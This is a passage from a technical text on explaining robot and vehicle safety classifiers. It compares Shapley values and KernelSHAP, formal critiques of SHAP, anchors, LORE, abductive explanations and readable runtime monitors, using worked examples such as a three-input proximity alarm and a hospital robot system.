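In the three-input example, LIME's weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 1.0, although the score is only 0.8 higher when all three features are true than when all three are false. Each feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the present score and the score of some reference situation, so the values always add up to that difference. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in the 1950s as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the features are the players and the score is what they earn.

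### Averaging over every order

Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest are absent. For now, an absent feature takes a fixed baseline value, such as "no person near". With $M$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

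If the features are switched from absent to present one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the score when $i$ is switched, averaged over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named these explanations SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Using older results from game theory, they showed that no other additive explanation has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline score plus all the Shapley values equals the present score. Missingness means that a feature marked as absent gets zero. Consistency means that if the classifier is changed so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its Shapley value does not fall. Shapley values also treat interchangeable features equally and give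 zero to any feature that never changes $v$. These results all take $v$ as given and do not show how to choose it.

For the three-input classifier, take the situation where nobody is near, the robot is slow and the view is clear as the baseline. Its score is 0.1, and the score to explain is 0.9. There are six orders:

| Order of switching on | $N$ adds | $F$ adds | $O$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$, $F$, $O$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
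| $N$, $O$, $F$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $F$, $N$, $O$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $F$, $O$, $N$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $O$, $N$, $F$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $O$, $F$, $N$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

Shapley values divide a rise in the score that has already happened among the inputs, but they do not predict the effect of changing one input. As with LIME's weight for speed, an operator might take the 0.133 as the drop to expect from slowing the robot, but the score would stay at 0.9. Speed gets credit only in the first order, where the robot speeds up near a person while the view is clear, which is not the present situation. Read the same way, the value for $N$ is too low, because the score would fall by 0.8, not 0.533, if the person stepped away.

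### KernelSHAP and its cost in queries

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, obtains Shapley values by the kind of regression that LIME uses. For each subset $S$ it builds a perturbation in which the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others are absent, and it queries the classifier. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving each subset the weight

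$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted sum has to match the classifier exactly for both, which gives local accuracy. Software either imposes these two matches as constraints or, as *shapr* (2025) describes, replaces infinity with a large number such as a million. With three features, the other six subsets each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.533, 0.133 and 0.133.

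LIME's kernel gives more weight to perturbations that resemble the case, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric. With seven features, a perturbation that changes either one or six of them has a weight of 1/7, while one that changes three or four has a weight of 1/70. Because KernelSHAP relies as much on distant situations as on near ones, it is local only in the sense that it divides up one score.

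*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that other weightings of the same regression also produce known quantities. Equal weights give the Banzhaf index, an older measure of voting power that averages a feature's contribution over all subsets instead of all orders. For the three-input classifier, the Banzhaf values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as LIME gives at unlimited kernel width. So on this example LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight the same eight queries.

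The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. The hospital system EASE has seven features and therefore 128 subsets, which require 128 queries if each absent feature has one baseline value. If KernelSHAP averages over 100 background situations instead, it needs about 12,700 queries, or 0.9 seconds at the 72 microseconds that EASE's classifier takes per prediction. A classifier with 45 features has 35 trillion subsets, and one query for each would take 80 years at the same speed.

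When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples subsets of them in proportion to the subsets' weights. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the regression is exact only when it includes every subset, though the estimates can be close with far fewer. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), the estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows. With a limited sample, two runs on the same situation can give different values, as they can with LIME.

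For classifiers that consist of decision trees, TreeSHAP can work out the output for each subset of inputs from the branching rules, without querying the classifier on each one. Benos, Tsaopoulos and colleagues (2025) state in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Human Activity Recognition for Human–Robot Collaboration in Agriculture* that the computation it needs grows with the square of the tree's depth. EASE's designers could use TreeSHAP, but it is not model-agnostic because it depends on the trees' structure.

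### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most classifiers can't accept a situation with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for it. These are the Shapley values for the same alarm under three different choices:

| Absent features take | Starting score | $N$ | $F$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values nobody near, slow, clear view | 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| The values person near, slow, clear view | 0.1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
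| The average over all eight inputs | 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

All three rows are correct. The first compares the alarm with an empty, quiet room. The second compares it with a slow robot near a person in plain view. $N$'s share is zero in the second row because the person is present in both situations. An operator who works near the robot all day may find the second comparison more useful.

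The choice of baseline matters even more in EASE. If the baseline for the published failing case is the same mission at 85 cm/s, speed receives the entire difference in predicted success, −0.941, and the other six features receive zero. If the baseline is an average mission, the patient's health and free-will profile will probably receive nonzero values too. A display of Shapley values therefore has to state the baseline, or the operator cannot know what the prediction is being compared with.

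Designers who have no single reference situation in mind usually average over recorded data in one of two ways. The marginal version draws values for the absent features from the data regardless of the present ones, while the conditional version draws them only from situations that match the present ones. The two versions give the same result if the features are independent, but can differ greatly if they are not.

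Suppose a classifier receives two features, whether a person is close and whether the gap is closing fast, but uses only the first. Its score is 0.9 if the person is close and 0.1 otherwise. In the recordings, both features are true half the time and both are false the other half. For a case where both are true, the marginal version assigns 0.4 to closeness and 0 to closing speed. The conditional version assigns 0.2 to each. In these recordings, the person is always close when the gap is closing fast, so knowing only the closing speed raises the expected score to 0.9, even though the classifier does not use that feature.

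Lundberg and Lee's paper contains both versions. It defines SHAP values by conditional averages, then assumes that the features are independent to make the values easier to compute, which turns them into marginal ones. KernelSHAP still uses the marginal version by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) treats this as an error and develops ways to estimate the conditional version, which *shapr* makes available in R and Python. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) argues instead that the marginal version is right, because explaining a classifier means intervening on its inputs, and that the conditional version wrongly credits features the classifier does not use.

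In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommended the marginal version for finding out what a classifier computes and the conditional version for learning about relationships in the world. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) found mathematical faults in both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, and doubted that dividing up credit gives people the kind of explanation they want.

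For explaining an alarm, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because an explanation that credits an unused feature is unfaithful. An operator who believed the conditional values above might try to reduce the closing speed, which this classifier ignores. However, the marginal version queries the classifier on combinations of feature values that may be physically impossible, as LIME's perturbations may be.

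The choice between marginal and conditional averages doesn't matter for EASE as published. Its designers drew every feature independently, so the two averages are the same over their training data. The choice would matter if someone averaged over a real hospital's missions, because elderly patients are presumably unsteady more often than young ones.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

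A more fundamental objection applies even when the features are independent and the Shapley values are exact. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge importance by logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the three-input alarm, $\{N, F\}$ and $\{N, O\}$ are both minimal sufficient sets, so all three features are relevant.

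Shapley values can contradict this kind of relevance. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, use an example with two yes-or-no features, here called $A$ and $B$, and a numerical output:

| $A$ | $B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. As long as $A$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $B$ is, so $A$ is sufficient and $B$ is irrelevant. To get the Shapley values, average the output over the rows that match the present features. The average is 0.75 with neither present, 1 with $A$ present, 1.25 with $B$ present and 1 with both. Then

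$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(1-0.75) + \tfrac12(1-1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(1.25-0.75) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

$A$, which determines the output, gets zero, and $B$, which is irrelevant, gets all the credit, because the averages include the first two rows, where $A$ is 0 and $B$ strongly affects the output. Using a fixed baseline does not correct the ranking either. With both features starting at 0, $A$ gets 0.5 and $B$ gets 1.

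The example is less damaging for a classifier that turns its score into a label. The four outputs could be rescaled to scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, holding $B$ at 1 also guarantees the label "unsafe", so $B$ is relevant to the label and irrelevant only to the exact score.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example that avoids this objection because its output is itself a label. The classifier has four yes-or-no features and returns 1 if the first is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, it returns 0. Switching on any one of the last three changes the output, but switching on the first cannot. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0.172 and the other three get −0.120 each, so the only irrelevant feature has the largest value.

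They then checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The rate per input is lower, and it is more relevant to a person looking at one alarm. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of 1,048,544 cases (10%) and ranked first in 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features. The rates may differ for classifiers trained on real data, because training does not pick a function at random from all the possible ones.

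One can defend Shapley values without disputing the arithmetic. They measure how a feature moves the score on average as the others vary, and a feature that is irrelevant in this case may matter a lot in others. But the objection holds when an operator reads the top of the list as the reason for this alarm, because the operator is asking about the present case.

### Repairs to the scores

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that using Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) narrowed this criticism to the choice of $v$ alone. Their main replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is always zero.

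Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, consider that replacement too coarse because it treats all insufficient sets as equally worthless. They instead take the minimal changes that would alter the prediction and count how many of the resulting inputs a set of fixed features rules out. For a single decision tree, the time needed to compute the scores grows only polynomially with the number of paths through the tree, but for other classifiers the number of minimal changes can grow exponentially.

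For the three-input alarm, the sufficiency rule gives $N$ 2/3 and the other two inputs 1/6 each, which is the original division of 0.533, 0.133 and 0.133 rescaled to add up to 1. The counting rule starts from the two minimal changes, removing the person or both slowing the robot and clearing the view, and gives $N$ 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The two repairs therefore give speed different shares, and both give it some of the credit even though slowing the robot alone would leave the alarm on. They keep irrelevant features off the list but do not prevent the misreading that Shapley values encourage.

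In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues also tried a fix that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on whether the prediction stays the same, instead of on the classifier's output. On six small decision trees, each with more than two possible outputs, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. But if a classifier only labels situations safe or unsafe, checking whether the prediction stays the same amounts to checking the label itself, so the modified version still fails on the four-feature example above.

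Checking sufficiency is hard for a complex classifier because it involves every possible input. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. It counts a set of features as sufficient if all sampled situations with the same values for those features have the same prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this is accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. The problem is worse with continuous features. If no other sampled situation has a robot speed of exactly 0.4137 m/s, speed alone will look sufficient, so someone has to decide how close two values must be to count as the same.

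Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tables of data and one set of images. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical rankings, the average was 0.84 for a decision tree with four features, between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees with 85 to 180 features, and zero for images of handwritten digits. They see "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the smallest tables but fair for the largest. The test doesn't show which ranking is better, because it compares SHAP with their own definition of importance. On the tables, nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per case on average, which is acceptable for a robot on a hospital errand but too slow for someone standing beside a moving robot arm.

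### Farm robots that recognise what a worker is doing

Benos and colleagues used ordinary SHAP values to study a classifier for shared harvesting work. The classifier recognises what a worker is doing so that a robot vehicle can adapt, but it does not predict danger directly. Twenty people on a farm in Greece walked 3.5 m to a crate, bent down, lifted it, carried it back and placed it on the vehicle. They did this three times with an empty crate and three times with one loaded to a fifth of their body weight. Each person wore five motion sensors, on the chest, neck, lower back and both wrists. Each sensor contained an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, all measuring along three axes, which gave 45 features in total.

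The researchers chose XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, as the classifier mainly because TreeSHAP can explain its predictions with little computation. It distinguished ten activities with 93% accuracy, but recognised only 83% of the moments when someone was bending towards a full crate. The 93% may overstate its accuracy, because successive windows of sensor data overlapped by half. Unless the split kept neighbouring windows together, the training data contained near-copies of the test data.

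Benos and colleagues ranked the features by averaging their absolute SHAP values over many samples and summing the results across all ten activities. Magnetometer readings made up 12 of the top 20, led by those from the lower back, neck and chest. Gyroscope readings from the wrists contributed least. The ranking can help an engineer decide which sensors to keep, but a worker cannot use it to find out why the robot has just mistaken bending for lifting, because averaging removes the individual case and taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect.

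The problem of absent features also affects the ranking. In their review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe signals from body-worn sensors as strongly correlated. Whether the lower back or the chest gets the credit may therefore depend on how the software fills in the missing features.

Benos and colleagues attribute the magnetometers' success to their sensitivity to posture and orientation. But participants walked to the crate empty-handed and carried it back, so if the course always ran in the same direction, compass bearing would also help distinguish walking with a crate from walking without one. A classifier that relied on bearing would fail in a field with a different layout. High SHAP values for the magnetometers are consistent with both explanations, and running the course in the opposite direction would show which is right.

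## Short rules: anchors, local trees and classifiers that explain themselves

LIME's weights and Shapley values do not specify which situations they apply to. An operator who learns that speed contributed 0.2 to one alarm therefore cannot tell whether it will contribute 0.2 to the next. A rule such as "unsafe because a person is near and the robot is fast" does specify this, because it applies whenever both conditions hold and does not cover other cases.

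Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin turned such rules into a model-agnostic method in *Anchors* (2018). One of their examples is a classifier that sorts film reviews by sentiment. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight, which would mislead anyone who then read a review containing "not good". Anchors instead produced the rule that "not" and "bad" together almost always lead to the label "positive".

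### What an anchor guarantees

An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the present case, under which the classifier almost always gives the same label however the other features vary. Let $f$ stand for the label here instead of the score, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the method draws its perturbations. A rule $A$ then has a precision and a coverage:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[A(z)=1\bigr]$$

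Precision is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule that keep the label of the case $x$. Coverage is the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least $\tau = 0.95$ and prefer the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. Because they can only estimate precision from samples, the guarantee is itself probabilistic:

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

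They set $\delta$ to 0.05. A rule that fixes every feature always qualifies, but it covers little more than the case itself. Cases close to the classifier's threshold tend to get rules like this. In one example, a classifier predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor needed nine conditions out of twelve features. Borderline alarms, which operators most need help with, would probably get similarly long rules.

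Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people apply anchors correctly. They asked 26 students with some machine-learning training to predict what a classifier would do on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the salary data, after one explanation, students who had seen an anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68% of the time for those who had seen LIME weights. But the anchor group answered only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. After a second explanation, the anchor group's advantage in accuracy disappeared (87% against 90%). On data about re-arrests, the two groups tied after one explanation, and the anchor group was more accurate after two (96% against 73%). The more consistent result is that anchors took less time to apply.

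### How the search works

The search starts from the empty rule, which every perturbation satisfies, and adds one condition per round. Testing every extension on thousands of perturbations would be slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each query to the classifier is a pull that wins if the label stays the same.

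The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on the precision of each candidate. It repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest average precision so far and whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. Sampling stops once the other candidate's upper bound exceeds the leading candidate's lower bound by no more than a tolerance of 0.1. If it is still unclear whether the leading candidate's precision reaches $\tau$, the algorithm draws more samples until it is clear.

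A search that follows only one rule cannot undo a bad first choice. The full method therefore uses beam search, which carries the ten best candidate rules from each round into the next. It discards any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can never increase coverage.

The public software differs from this description. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default version looks for the shortest qualifying rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, which can take a lot of computation to find. Short rules usually cover more, but a single condition on a rare value can cover less than two conditions on common ones. More worryingly, *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) reports that the label stated in an anchor sometimes differs from the label the classifier gave. An operator could then see an alarm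 alongside an explanation of why the situation is "safe".

In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that anchors took an average of 0.18 to 8.5 seconds per explanation for tables of features, depending on the classifier, and 61 seconds for photographs. Their own version roughly halves these times by storing partly finished rules and adapting them to similar new cases. They ran both versions with $\delta = 0.6$, which by the formula above requires only 40% confidence. Both would probably take longer at 95%.

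### Two equally good reasons for one alarm

In the three-input example, the alarm to explain occurred when a person was near, the robot was moving fast and the view was occluded. Suppose each input is equally likely to be true or false.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.375 | 1 |
| near | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| fast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| occluded | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| near and fast | 1 | 0.25 |
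| near and occluded | 1 | 0.25 |
| fast and occluded | 0.5 | 0.25 |

"Near" is the best rule in the first round, but its precision is below 0.95. In the second round, "near and fast" and "near and occluded" both reach a precision of 1 with the same coverage. They satisfy the definition equally well, so the software returns whichever one its sampling or tie-breaking puts first.

An operator who sees only the rule "near and fast" may slow the robot, which would leave the alarm on. The rule correctly gives conditions that are enough to keep the label, but the operator wanted to know how to remove it. Displaying both rules would at least show that slowing down leaves a second reason for the alarm.

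### Whose situations the guarantee covers

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, so the precision can change with that choice. In the three-input classifier, when a person is near, the label is "unsafe" unless the robot is slow and the view is clear. If "fast" and "occluded" each occur independently with probability $p$, the precision of "near" alone is $1-(1-p)^2$.

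At $p = 0.5$ this gives the 0.75 in the table. If the perturbations come from a cluttered test hall where $p = 0.8$, the precision is 0.96, and the search stops at "near" without adding another condition. On a factory floor where robots usually slow down for people and sight lines are good, $p$ might be 0.1, and the same rule has a precision of 0.19. The 0.96 was correct for the test hall, but the factory floor has a different mix of situations.

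Anchors can also be empty when alarms are rare. If the classifier labels at least 95% of the sampled situations safe, a rule with no conditions qualifies as an anchor for every "safe" label, and no other rule can have larger coverage. The explanation for a missed failure would then be blank. Engineers can avoid this by sampling the two labels evenly, but that moves the sampling distribution further from the one the robot works in.

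The remaining 5% of perturbations may also matter more than the other 95%. Suppose the rule "the nearest person is more than 2 m away" keeps the label "safe" in 96% of perturbations, and in all the others the person is running towards the robot. The rule would meet the 95% standard even though it omits the hazard.

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the rule and copy the rest together from a row of real data. This is more realistic than LIME's independent draws, but the kept and copied values can still contradict each other. For images, they paste parts of another picture around the regions the rule keeps. They call the result "quite unrealistic". *GANchors* (2019) makes the same criticism and uses generative models to produce more plausible pictures.

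Shortening an anchor for display can cancel its precision guarantee. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) cut longer anchors to their first three conditions so that lay users could read them. The search normally adds a fourth condition because three were not precise enough, so the shortened version can no longer be relied on.

### LORE: a small tree fitted around the case

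LORE (local rule-based explanations) gets its rules from a surrogate decision tree. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, criticise LIME and anchors for generating neighbours without regard to where the label changes. They instead use a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines candidate inputs over several generations and keeps the most suitable. One run searches for neighbours that share the case's label, and another for neighbours with the opposite label. LORE then fits an ordinary decision tree to the two sets, which together form a balanced sample around the boundary.

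The explanation consists of a rule and a list of changes that would alter the label. The rule comes from the path the case follows through the tree. The changes come from the paths that lead to the other label and conflict with the case in the fewest conditions. In an invented loan example, the bank refuses a 22-year-old without a job or a car who asks for 10,000. The rule is that the applicant is at most 25, has no job and wants more than 5,000. The listed changes are being over 25 and asking for at most 5,000, or having a clerk's job and a car.

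For the three-input alarm, a tree fitted to all eight input combinations splits first on whether a person is near. It then splits on speed or occlusion, which are equally informative, so LORE has the same tie as anchors. If it splits on speed, the rule is "near and fast". The only change LORE lists is for the person to leave, which someone in a hospital bed cannot do. LORE omits the alternative, slowing the robot and clearing the view, because it changes two conditions instead of one.

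Guidotti and colleagues guarantee only that these rules agree with the tree, not with the classifier. Anyone who wants to rely on a listed change should test it by making the change in the input and querying the classifier. LORE's rules also don't include a figure comparable to an anchor's precision, so the operator cannot see how well the tree fits the classifier.

### Reasons without exceptions

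The minimal sufficient sets that Huang and Marques-Silva used to criticise Shapley values can also serve as explanations. Marques-Silva (2023) calls them abductive explanations in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*. Fixing the values of the features in such a set guarantees the label whatever values the other features take, without a sampling distribution or a 5% allowance for exceptions.

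To find one, a program starts with all the features fixed and tries to release them one at a time. After each release, an automated reasoner looks for an input that agrees with the remaining fixed features but gets another label. If it finds one, the program fixes the feature again. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features, but a single check can be very hard. The reasoner needs the classifier written out as logic, so the method is not model-agnostic. Marques-Silva says that practical tools exist for some classifiers, including the boosted trees that EASE uses, but that neural networks remain difficult.

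The same check can test an anchor, and *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes a tool that also lists the counterexamples. For boosted trees, Marques-Silva reports that the share of incorrect anchors ranged from 3% to 99.7% across five data sets and was above 80% on four of them.

These results are weaker evidence against anchors than they appear. A single exception anywhere makes an anchor count as incorrect, although anchors are only meant to hold in 95% of cases. The check also assumes that every combination of input values is possible. When *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) excluded inputs that contradict patterns extracted from the data, some of the counterexamples disappeared. For a robot, this means adding a constraint that a gap cannot shrink when nobody is moving. Even so, an engineer should not assume that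 an anchor's prediction holds whenever its conditions are met.

### A monitor that is its own explanation

Some researchers would avoid all these approximations by using a classifier that people can read. Even Yu and colleagues, whose work makes anchors faster, say that explanations added afterwards should not replace readable models when such models are feasible. Kundu and colleagues judge built-in explanations more faithful, but harder to transfer to new data sets because they depend on carefully designed inputs.

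Peddi and Bezzo (2021), in *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments*, built such a monitor for a mobile robot. It predicts whether the robot will interfere with a person, that is, make them leave their intended path. The classifier uses eight features: the person's relative position along and across the robot's direction of travel, relative heading, distance, the rate at which the distance changes, the speeds of the person and the robot, and the robot's lane. They trained it on recorded encounters in which the robot did not react to people.

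For each new observation, the monitor collects the recorded encounters that most resemble it and grows a decision tree from them. The tree makes the prediction, so the path through it is the actual basis for the label. In the published example, a person is 4.93 m away and the gap is shrinking at 0.43 m/s. The monitor predicts interference because the rate of change in distance is below 0.24 m/s (the rate is negative when the gap shrinks) and the person is less than 1.76 m ahead along the robot's direction of travel.

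This explanation is faithful, but the robot cannot act on it because both conditions depend partly on the person. Peddi and Bezzo therefore grow a second tree. They keep the features that depend on the person close to their present values, let the robot's speed and lane vary, and allow the tree to split only on speed and lane. In the example, this tree predicts no interference below 0.25 m/s in any lane, or between 0.35 and 0.45 m/s. The robot, which had been travelling at 0.6 m/s, picks the option whose recorded encounters are least mixed between the two labels. Here that option is a speed below 0.25 m/s in a lane under 0.5. The robot then steers towards where it would be if it had already made the change.

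These rules permit 0.2 and 0.4 m/s but not 0.3, which is odd. Perhaps the slowest robot passes behind the person and the faster one in front, or perhaps there were too few recordings at 0.3. An engineer can't tell which from the rules, but can see the gap, which a list of weights would have hidden, and check the recordings.

In 50 simulated runs among ten people, the method eliminated interference 72% of the time, and its tree operations took 30 to 90 milliseconds. The failures occurred in dense crowds, with seven or more people nearby on average. In a laboratory run with two people and a required distance of 1 m, the robot never came closer than 1.23 m. When Peddi and Bezzo removed much of the training data, the robot came within 0.91 m of a person. The monitor added that encounter to its data, and on the next run the closest approach was 2.13 m.

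Peddi and Bezzo did not test whether the explanations helped anyone, or whether a less readable classifier would have avoided more interference. An operator can read each tree, but because the method grows a new one for every observation, a safety engineer cannot inspect them all before the robot goes into service. The trees also change as the robot records more encounters.

Readable trees can mislead, too. Marques-Silva shows a tree with eight paths, six of which contain conditions that the prediction does not need. A tree for the three-input classifier has the same fault if it tests speed before occlusion. When a person is near, the robot is slow and the view is occluded, the tree gives the path "near, slow, occluded". An operator could conclude that the slow speed is part of the danger, although "near and occluded" is enough for the prediction.

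### Two readable monitors and their errors

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor to predict when a car's camera system would miss an object. Its inputs describe the viewing conditions, such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast. It uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Each rule compares the current conditions with a typical example, so a person can look at a photograph, such as one of an overcast city street, and see what the rule refers to. The monitor learned ten rules from 6,127 images, and two of the rules mark conditions as unreliable. Each rule's conclusion is harder to read than its conditions because it is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

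Salvi and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that the fuzzy monitor keeps the system available, but not that it increases safety more than the alternatives. The monitor raised false alarms on 1.4% of the test images, against 24% for a monitor that guessed at random. But it caught errors on only 1.75% of the images and missed them on 39.7%, so it detected about 4% of the errors, while random guessing detected about half. Roughly 11 images had errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them.

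They attribute the small gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the camera system was unreliable. This can't be the whole explanation, since errors remained on about 40% of the images. The readable format isn't clearly to blame, because a neural network given the same inputs detected only about 7% of the errors. Weather and brightness may be poor predictors of whether the system will overlook a particular car.

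The second monitor checks whether a position of a robot arm would cause a collision. In *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*, Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to label 300,000 positions of a six-jointed arm. They trained a forest of decision trees on half of these and kept only 23 weighted rules extracted from it. One rule predicts a collision if the second joint is below −90° and the third is above 45°. An engineer who knows the work cell can check this against the obstacle behind the arm, and all 23 rules fit on one page. A query takes about four microseconds, which is about 23,000 times faster than their unoptimised simulator.

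At settings that catch most collisions, about 67% of the positions that the rules flag are real collisions. Jafarian and colleagues regard the loss relative to the forest as modest. But roughly half of their positions were collisions, so if the rules catch nearly all of those, they must also flag close to half of the free positions. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a planner that can try thousands of alternatives, but not for a person who has to respond to each one.

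The collisions that the rules miss cluster where clearance is small, and Jafarian and colleagues advise checking every planned movement in the simulator. The rules contain only joint angles and hold only if nothing else in the cell moves, so they don't protect a person who walks in. Whether safety engineers benefit from the rules has not yet been studied.

### What readability costs in the hospital

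In EASE, a single decision tree reached an AUC of 0.926, against 0.988 for gradient boosting. This means the tree rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen success about 7.4% of the time, roughly six times as often as the boosted classifier (about 1.2%). The readable tree's explanations would match its predictions exactly, but more of those predictions would be wrong, and an operator without independent knowledge of the patient could not tell which.

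Designers who control a classifier's training can give up some accuracy to make its explanations more faithful. *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (2025) describes a classifier for a simulated three-fingered hand that was penalised during training for disagreeing with a simple, readable model. Raising the penalty increased the agreement between the two, measured as an AUC, from 0.786 to 0.956, while the classifier's own AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.812. The explanation became more faithful because the classifier became more like the simple model. The loss of accuracy is small, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier cannot use this method.

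EASE's designers could also keep the accurate classifier and compute sufficient reasons that hold without exception, because formal tools can handle boosted trees. In their basic form, such reasons fix a feature at its exact value, so a reason such as "the speed is 40 cm/s and the patient is elderly" would guarantee nothing at 41 cm/s. The rule would be more useful if it gave a range instead, and the reasoner would check the whole range. Where the classifier has only seven or eight meaningful features, designers should still train a readable one for comparison. If the readable classifier misses no more failures than the complex one, there is little reason to deploy one that needs a separate method to explain it.

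## The smallest change that would alter the prediction

Rules and sufficient reasons describe the conditions that keep a label unchanged, but an operator facing an alarm usually wants to know how to clear it. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the situation to which the classifier would give the other label. For the slow robot in the hospital system EASE, one counterfactual is "if the robot had been travelling at 85 cm/s, the prediction would have been success".

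Anyone who can query the classifier can verify a counterfactual by submitting the changed input and checking that it gets the other label. This test doesn't work for a LIME weight or a Shapley value. A counterfactual that passes is faithful to the classifier, but only for that one input.

### The nearest input with the other label

For most alarms, a great many inputs would get the label "safe", including some that have almost nothing in common with the present situation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the closest one:

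$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x'$ is the changed input, $y'$ is the desired score and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the present situation $x$. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises large changes. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can get stuck at a solution that is the best only among nearby ones.

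For the distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes to the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is its typical distance from its median in the data:

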